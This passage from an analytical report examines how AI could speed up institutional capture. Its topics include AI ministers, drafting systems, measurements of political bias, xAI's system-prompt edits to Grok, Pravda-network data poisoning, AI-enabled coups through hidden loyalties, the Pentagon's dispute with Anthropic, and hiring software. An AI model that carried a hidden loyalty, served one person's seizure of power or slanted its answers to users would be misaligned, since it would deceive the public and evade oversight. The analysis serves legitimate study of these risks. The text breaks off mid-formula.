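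In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would rid public procurement of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The president's decree gave Rama responsibility for creating the virtual minister, so a human politician remained accountable. No evidence emerged in the following months that Diella had awarded a contract. In December a court put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

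Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary for patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. A clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage, but the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. That payment rule could influence decisions more than any political slant in the software.

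Judges' offices use AI too, sometimes without the judge's knowledge. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that an intern and a law clerk had used chatbots on draft rulings. Both rulings contained serious errors and went out before the usual checks. The judges withdrew them after lawyers complained.

### The person who signs and the system that drafts

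In most of these cases a person still signs the decision, but Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that the signer may come to have very little control over it. Niu distinguishes the right to decide from the practical ability to govern. A ruler who can't read all the documents depends on whoever chooses, summarises and answers them, and that intermediary can gain power without any change in the law.

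Niu takes three examples from imperial China. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the court a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had contradicted him. Niu compares this to training that rewards AI models for answers people like, which can teach a model to agree with its user. In the late Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gained the power to choose which reports the emperor saw first. A search system does something similar when it passes ten documents to a model and leaves out the rest. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink. He could write a different reply, but that took much more work.

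Suppose an official receives 20 AI drafts a day. Reading and approving each one takes five minutes, and checking it against the original records takes another two hours. Approving all 20 takes 100 minutes, which leaves time in an eight-hour day to check three of them, or 15%. The official can reject any draft, but will usually have no particular reason to. A slant in the other 17 would pass with a genuine human signature and without anyone breaking a rule.

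Niu's statistical evidence is much weaker than this reasoning. He examined ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 (80 country-years) and tested whether countries with better online public services had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1, the chance that a database recorded any AI incident there fell by about 10 percentage points. This result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A second version meets it but uses only six countries. The index also had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

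Niu accepts that the data can't show whether digital governments hide failures or prevent them. More fundamentally, the index measures online services, not AI, and most of the study period came before officials had chatbots. The database also covers failures by private companies, which have little to do with who prepares a minister's papers. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that AI has shifted decisions inside governments.

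The Chinese examples also vary in how well they fit AI. Zhao Gao's courtiers knew the animal was a deer and lied out of fear, while a minister with a flattering chatbot may be misinformed. The Ming comparison is closer, but Ming emperors were hardly controlled by their secretaries. The Jiajing emperor had a former chief secretary executed in 1548. His grandson, the Wanli emperor, left many documents unanswered and posts unfilled for years. He could refuse to cooperate, but doing so badly harmed the government, which partly supports Niu's point.

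A drafting system may also lack the allies, relatives and ambitions that a chancellor had, so anyone looking for capture should examine the people who choose its instructions and documents. A ministry can also give the same file to a second model at little cost, although two models that draw on the same records may omit the same things.

One of Niu's modern cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme, supports the opposite conclusion. The scheme used automated income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients, and Niu writes that the system insulated the cabinet from its effects. But a royal commission found in 2023 that officials had legal advice before the scheme began that it would need a change in the law. The proposal to cabinet left this out, so people had filtered what cabinet saw before the software sent any demands.

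### A state that needs fewer people

Niu is concerned with officials who stay in their posts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what happens if AI replaces them, along with most other workers. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people to function. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its decisions, so even a dictator has some reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too far.

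AI could weaken a government's dependence on its people through decisions that each seem sensible. A ministry automates an office because AI is cheaper, an army buys autonomous weapons because a rival has them, and a government prefers AI staff because they don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Eventually, most tax could come from companies that run on AI, and the police could need few recruits. Elections may continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring the public. Companies that profit from automation can also use their wealth to lobby for more of it, while workers lose the bargaining power needed to object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and perhaps extinction, without anyone planning it.

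Their best historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Many such states are undemocratic, but political scientists disagree about the cause. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals generally didn't make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government that depends on its people can also treat them badly, as the Soviet Union did with the workers and soldiers it needed. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how much of a government's responsiveness depends on it.

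This could make institutional capture easier, since a movement that took over such a state would need to persuade or replace fewer people. It wouldn't itself be capture, because no movement has to benefit.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone trying to seize power has always needed many helpers, and that the helpers' ability to refuse has been an important protection. Advanced AI could remove that protection in three ways. A head of government could openly deploy AI staff and military systems that obey only one person. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which the systems might pass on to later models they help develop. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or persuade on a scale that nobody else could match.

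The more people an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If it needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 92%. If it needs five, the chance is 23%. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what their colleagues do. A leader can also often replace one person who refuses. But a refusal also warns others, and a leader who expects one may not give the order.

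Identical copies of an AI model don't provide this protection, because fifty of them are likely to respond in much the same way as one. This could also work against the leader. If the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, the leader won't find a copy that obeys them. The outcome then depends on how the developer trained the model and who can change it.

Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems that are much more capable and trusted than a tool for summarising letters. Their argument is strongest for armies and police forces, where a few people can do the most damage if nobody refuses their orders.

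### Logs, judges and slow adoption

The most practical reply to these fears is that auditors can test AI repeatedly and read its records, as they could with an AI tutor. An auditor can run 1,000 benefit claims through a system, change only the applicants' names or political affiliations, and run them again. The same test would not work on an official, who would remember the cases. Niu wants a system's records to include the documents it left out, which would help auditors find a consistent slant.

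These advantages disappear if nobody keeps the records. In August 2026 the US National Archives told agencies that using AI for "personal convenience" is exempt from the rules on keeping records, according to Will (2026) in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The guidance sets out when agencies should keep AI material but offers no single rule for all cases, as Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Archives can't keep every trivial question, but a private summary that shaped an important decision could also go unrecorded. In October the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a briefing on how the government keeps records of AI that informed Trump's military operations, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

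Courts have already caught government agencies citing sources that don't exist. A federal judge found that the US health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on such citations, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the false citations to AI, which is plausible, but they aren't enough to prove it. In July another judge, a Trump appointee, rebuked the Justice Department for a filing that cited a non-existent case and was probably AI-generated, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026).

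A summary that cites only real studies but leaves out the inconvenient ones is much harder to catch than an invented case, which anyone can look up. Judges see only the decisions that someone challenges, and their power to correct a bad rule may also shrink. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel an agency's rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they may not, a successful challenge might protect only the people who brought it.

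Elections offer a broader remedy, because a new government could replace an AI system or its instructions within days. Replacing people can take much longer, and Poland still hasn't resolved the status of judges appointed under the previous government. AI staff that follow lawful instructions would also work as readily for a reformer as for the government before. But this remedy works only if elections remain fair, and Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who would prevent that.

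Adoption has also been slower than the announcements suggest. This gives governments time to write rules on records and human review, but it doesn't refute the arguments about what happens later. Staff cuts may push agencies to adopt AI before they are ready to supervise it. By January 2026 the Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to check what Gemini wrote.

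## 2023 to 2026: the contest over who sets a model's values

Google had shaped how Gemini writes about politics and law long before the Transportation Department used it to draft a regulation. A model's values depend on decisions at five points, and different people control each of them.

| Point | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer and, to a small degree, anyone who publishes online | Very little |
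| Post-training | The developer, or anyone if the model is free to download | Only how the model then behaves |
| Written specification | The developer | All of it, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business that builds on the model | Usually nothing, though some developers publish theirs |
| Choice of supplier | The customer | Public contracts, but rarely the reasons for them |

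In post-training, workers or other AI models score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company rewards, such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Changing a model this way can take little data. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used about 1,000 prompts to retrain a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Its score for describing left-wing and right-wing subjects in similar terms rose from 21% to 62%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested. Someone who wanted to increase a slant could presumably use the same technique.

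The specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Both are public, so critics can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. The system prompt is the quickest to change, and business customers can write their own. Anthropic notes that these customers don't have to follow its standards on political balance and can set Claude up to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A campaign group could therefore make Claude partisan in its own app, even if the same model is even-handed on Anthropic's website.

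### Why measurements of slant disagree

Most academic tests give a model a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of voters. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six leading models this way, and all six leaned left. On the 500 questions that most divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. When one added sentence said the questioner was a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

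Törnberg and Schimmel think that models may give left-leaning answers to please a questioner they take to be a left-wing academic. When asked which answer the questioner wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. This is suggestive, but the researchers accept that a model's account of its reasons may not match how it works. Answers that already lean left also have less room to move further left. The result shows that questionnaire results can't be used to predict what a conservative user will read. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) adds that a multiple-choice test forces an answer from a model that would refuse a real user, and fails to detect a model that gives way after several rounds of argument.

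Another method is to ask the public. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 issues. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

The Washington Post put questions from that study to newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the figure was 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek, 43% for Claude, 40% for xAI's Grok and 7% for Gemini. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the result.

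A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, could reproduce it, but only with the newspaper's instructions. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell as the author removed them:

| Conditions | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
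| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, which few Republicans support. Dropping such questions is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the slant. Under stricter scoring, 73% of GPT-5.5's remaining answers showed some preference for the left, even though most of them presented both sides, compared with 30% of Claude's.

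Developers' own tests produce more flattering results. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as for essays supporting and opposing a policy, and checked whether they helped both sides equally well. Gemini scored 97%, Grok 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude did the main grading, although GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. The comparison was also uneven because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

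OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged. It looks for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 responses were political, nearly 1% of the political ones could be biased.

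These methods give different results mainly because they measure different things. A model could write excellent essays for both parties and pass Anthropic's test, yet take the left's side whenever a questionnaire forces it to choose. Phan and colleagues look for subtler differences, such as when a model criticises Christianity at length but answers the same request about Islam with warnings. On their measure of consistent wording, Gemini scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 38%, although the Post's test found a large gap between them. Choosing which subjects count as a fair pair is a political judgment. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy, for example on vaccines, where one side has much better evidence.

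Most leading models probably lean somewhat to the left in American terms, though less than the Post's headline figure suggests. None of the tests shows that anyone planned this. Arya, a model the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. A common source, such as similar training text, explains this better than a plot inside each company. The LessWrong post also suggests that developers train models to defer to expert institutions and to suit users in many countries, and that most of the people doing this work live in the liberal San Francisco Bay Area. The last of these would be a form of self-selection, like the one sociologists found among professors.

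### American and Chinese rules

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies affecting AI. The order covers only what the government buys, and in it Trump says the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work (Federal Register, 2025).

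In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order's two requirements. Models must be truthful, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Suppliers must provide their usage policy, a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and a way to report biased answers. For sensitive uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

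These disclosure rules are useful whatever a buyer's politics. But Vought's memo sets no score a model must reach, so an agency could find bias in almost any model or in none. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist who worked on the survey of 10,007 Americans, warns in *AI's Political Architecture* that without a way to measure bias, the policy could slide into censorship. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) accuse the administration of forcing companies to adopt its own ideology. They openly oppose the administration, but the order does name only one side's ideology as a danger.

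The draft rules have since become milder. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that named diversity policies as an example of "ideological dogmas" and gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version dropped both provisions after industry objected. The new version kept the duty to follow the two principles but gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix problems. There is little sign so far that the order has changed how models answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

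China's rules are much more specific. A technical standard from February 2024 tells developers how to check that a model respects "core socialist values". They must reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes content undermining the state. They must also keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by blocking every question about Chinese politics. But DeepSeek's chatbot does refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, according to Mitra and colleagues.

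But the Chinese government loses much of this control once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. The rules also don't determine a model's position on other countries' politics. In the Post's test, DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which China uses more than any other country.

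### Grok and Grokipedia

Elon Musk has intervened in the politics of his chatbot, Grok, more openly than any other owner. In July 2025 Grok answered a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his main concerns. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, which were mostly about social issues.

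xAI did much of this through the system prompt. In early July it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and removed the instructions it blamed. Two months later the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each, despite the new order on neutrality.

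Musk's control is more limited than these incidents suggest. A year later, Grok's one-sided answers in the Post's test still leaned left more often than right. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which The Decoder points out matched Musk's own view. An owner can apparently change a model's answers on a few subjects he cares about much more easily than its general political leaning.

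In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, so Grokipedia is a counter-institution like the Institute of Economic Affairs, but it didn't need decades of recruitment. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many of them copied largely from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the two encyclopedias that November and found that Grokipedia relied more often on sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times.

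Grokipedia can also influence people who never visit it. In January 2026 The Guardian found that ChatGPT had cited it nine times when answering just over a dozen questions, mostly on obscure subjects. Other developers may include its articles in their training text. If they do, one company's choices could affect its competitors' models without their agreement.

### Text written for chatbots

Russian propagandists also seem to have thought of influencing AI models through the models' training text. In February 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed a network of websites, now known as the Pravda network, that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in 2025 that the sites were really meant for the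 software that collects text for AI models.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of 450 answers. But in many of its prompts, NewsGuard treated the story as true or asked the chatbot to write an article based on it, and it didn't publish the full set of prompts.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller problem in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, worded in different ways and sent from two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the Pravda sites, often to warn about them. The chatbots referred to the sites most often on obscure subjects that reliable news outlets hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that chatbots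 cite these sites because better sources are missing, not because anyone has successfully manipulated the models.

Their study is more convincing, partly because its questions are closer to what ordinary users might ask. Neither study tested whether training on Pravda articles had changed a model, since chatbots can also find the articles by searching the web when they answer. Developers may find it difficult to prevent influence through training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still alter a model's behaviour.

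### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove limits Anthropic had set on military use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz) reports that the Pentagon refused any restrictions. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to label the company a security risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither man cited a legal basis.

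The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal because it punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The law in the second case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers the risk that someone might "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to disrupt how it works. The majority applied this law, which sounds aimed at foreign spies, to an American supplier that had stated its limits openly. The judges pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over a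 military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every developer has that ability, so the reasoning could apply to Google or OpenAI too. The majority said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI policy. Even so, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other companies could become more careful about publicising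 disputes with the department. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters choose the government that directs the army, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Unlike a company that sells rifles, the developer of a model may also be able to change what its product will do after the sale. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from another supplier. The designation went further by letting the department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. If the government can do that to any company that refuses its terms, developers will have a strong financial reason to remove restrictions that the government dislikes, including some that might one day lead an AI system to refuse an unlawful order.

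### The charge against effective altruists

Critics in both parties and in the AI industry have accused a network of donors linked to effective altruism of a long march through AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members prioritize preventing disasters caused by advanced AI. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

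Politico made the best-documented version of the charge in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Two years later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". Several of Anthropic's early investors were effective altruists.

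There was a plan, and it was public. The careers group 80,000 Hours has for years encouraged readers to take jobs in AI policy, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. Shared funding and training are evidence of coordination, but Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't tell fellows what to recommend. Congressional offices also know that Horizon pays the fellows they host. The fellows are therefore placed openly, like the Conservative Partnership Institute's trainees, though an office might not ask where Horizon's own money comes from.

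Supporters gained posts, although a dozen or so fellows is few for a Congress with thousands of staff. In the laboratories, their clearest attempt to use such posts failed. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat. In November 2023 two directors with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, joined two others in dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and both women left the board. Toner later said the directors had acted because Altman had withheld information from them, which would be an ordinary reason for a board to dismiss a chief executive.

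People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, so nobody needed to place staff there. Daniela Amodei, its president, has said she doesn't identify as an effective altruist. Even if many of her colleagues do, staff who care about safety aren't diverting the company from its stated purpose of developing AI safely. A better test would be whether Anthropic uses safety rules to hold back competitors, as Sacks claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that Anthropic supported much of the administration's AI policy and that the company's own proposals exempted smaller companies.

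The best evidence of a changed decision is President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Politico found that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped draft the order after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND replied that it had given advice at the White House's request and that donors didn't influence its conclusions. Donald Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Groups linked to effective altruism had also campaigned for a stricter state bill in California, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

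Persuasion and self-selection could explain much of this influence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, warned publicly about AI in 2023 and could get politicians' attention without the help of a fellow in Congress. People who fear AI are also more likely to apply for jobs regulating it. Congress has few technical experts of its own and has borrowed scientists from outside bodies since the 1970s. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows there. The donors' network has openly placed people and probably affected some rules, but US policy has gone against it too often since 2024 to support the charge of capture.

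## Would AI speed up gradual capture, and what would guard against it?

A movement that places fellows in government offices has to wait for them to gain influence. If an AI model drafts part of an institution's work, whoever controls the model can change that work without placing anyone. Extending the replacement formula shows how large the difference could be.

### One update compared with decades of hiring

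As before, s is the share of posts that a movement's supporters hold. Assume that supporters slant everything they write and that their colleagues slant nothing. A model drafts a share m of the institution's work, and a fraction v of its drafts carry the slant. Reviewers restore a fraction q of the drafts to what the staff would have written themselves. The slanted share of the institution's output is then

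(1 − m)s + m[(1 − q)v + q·s]

The first term covers work that people write unaided, and the second covers the AI drafts. The table applies the formula to the movement in the earlier worked example, which starts with 5% of posts, for the case where AI drafts half the work. The last column shows how long the movement would need to gain the same share of posts through hiring if it filled 60% of appointments and turnover were 4%.

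| Drafts with the slant (v) | Drafts that reviewers correct (q) | Slanted output after one update | Years of hiring for the same share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 52.5% | 49 |
| 100% | Half | 28.75% | 14 |
| 100% | Four fifths | 14.5% | 5 |
| 20% | None | 12.5% | 4 |

The movement needs 42 years of hiring to hold half the posts. An update that makes an AI model fully slanted has a greater effect than that within a day if nobody reviews it. With careful review, the update has only as much effect as five years of hiring.

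The formula simplifies to s + m(1 − q)(v − s), so the update adds little if AI drafts little of the work or reviewers correct most of it. If the model is less slanted than the staff, v − s is negative and the update reduces the slant. For example, if supporters hold 60% of posts and a model that slants 5% of its drafts starts doing half the work without review, the slanted share falls from 60% to 32.5%. AI could therefore weaken an existing capture as quickly as it could create a new one.

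Personnel records give good figures for turnover, and voter files sometimes give a rough value for s. The other inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for m in a ministry or court. Estimates of v depend heavily on the test, as the replication of the Washington Post's experiment showed. Its questions were all political, while most official documents deal with matters such as pensions and permits, so v = 100% is an extreme assumption.

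An experiment on hiring gives a rough value for q. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations all favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They would have chosen it half the time on their own, so at 90% they had corrected about a fifth of the slant: (1 − 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With q at 20%, the first row of the table becomes 43%.

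People followed moderately biased recommendations even more closely, and those with hiring experience did no better. The study was about race and used fictional applicants, so officials who know their subject and are accountable for their decisions may correct more. But the share corrected would have to rise from a fifth to four fifths for review to be an effective defence.

### AI as gatekeeper

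Slanted screening of job applicants has a more lasting effect than a slanted draft of one decision, because it affects who makes decisions for years afterwards. A few companies supply much of the screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used one supplier, HireVue. According to Keohan and Kralev, the US State Department also ranks Foreign Service candidates partly by software, and human assessors then review only the top tier in each career track.

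Bommasani and colleagues studied records of about 4 million applications made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 through another supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. A model then compared their results with those of at least 50 people the employer had chosen from those already in the same role. If the chosen employees share an outlook that affects how they play, the model will rate applicants who share it more highly, which resembles the earlier assumption that insiders favour their own.

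The software recommended against 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. An applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs to reduce that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if employers decided independently. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that human prejudice varies widely between employers. That makes it easier to escape.

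Most research on these systems concerns race and sex, not politics. One exception is a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues, which found that political affiliation affected how language models screened résumés. Attitudes to AI are another useful test. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés so that the same person sounded either neutral or cautious about AI. The cautious version stressed checking and human oversight in a professional tone. All seven models preferred the neutral version, by a margin (wins minus losses) of 16% to 81% of comparisons.

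Mao and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate company boards. Boards whose members trusted AI approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, while cautious boards approved 14.9%. The researchers told the simulated members what attitude to take, so this is weak evidence about real directors. Still, software that gives AI sceptics lower scores could help choose the managers who later decide how much to rely on that software. *BiasLab* (2026) found that models uniformly favour using AI in hiring, and warns employers not to ask a model whether to use AI for this purpose.

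### How much an update can undo

Updates can also remove a slant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the later models did, and nine of them favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference. A slant can reverse within a year or two, and outsiders can measure the change. But each reversal could also have changed how employers who adopted the new model treated applicants, without any of them deciding to change their policy.

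Outsiders can sometimes find the cause of a slant too. X, Elon Musk's social network, publishes the instructions for a feature in which Grok explains users' posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested the feature on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's comments supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time and found that an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 of the 24 points.

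Researchers can also examine the internal activity of a model that anyone can download. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a single pattern of internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text and affects what the model writes. Auditors could use such a pattern to measure a model's political lean, though partisans could also use it to strengthen that lean.

Customers who dislike one model can switch to another, although the choice may be narrow. When *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to answer as American voters, even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Public anger can also force a developer to retreat. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to create images of people about three weeks after launch, because it had shown Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German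 soldiers. Such a reaction depends on people noticing the slant, which is much harder in a summary than in a picture.

An update also can't remove people whom slanted software has already helped to hire. Suppose 15% of an institution's staff and applicants support a movement, and the software shortlists a quarter of applicants, including every supporter. Supporters then make up 60% of the shortlist. If they receive the same share of appointments for four years, at 4% annual turnover, their share of posts rises to about 22%. Half of that gain would remain 17 years after someone corrects the software.

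Staff may meanwhile lose the ability to notice a slant. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect AI to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in the skill. This would lower q in the formula over time. An institution could replace its model in a day, but by then it might have few people able to judge whether the new one was better.

### Opinions that feed back into models

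Developers train models on what people write, and people increasingly learn from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a population's views more uniform and then very hard to change. In their mathematical model, people tell an AI system their beliefs, and it reports back a combination of them. Each person treats that result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinion, so they become more confident. The system then learns from their new confidence, and the cycle continues.

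Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ1 the weight the system gives to each person's belief, and λ2 the weight each person gives to the system's. The group becomes certain of something false if

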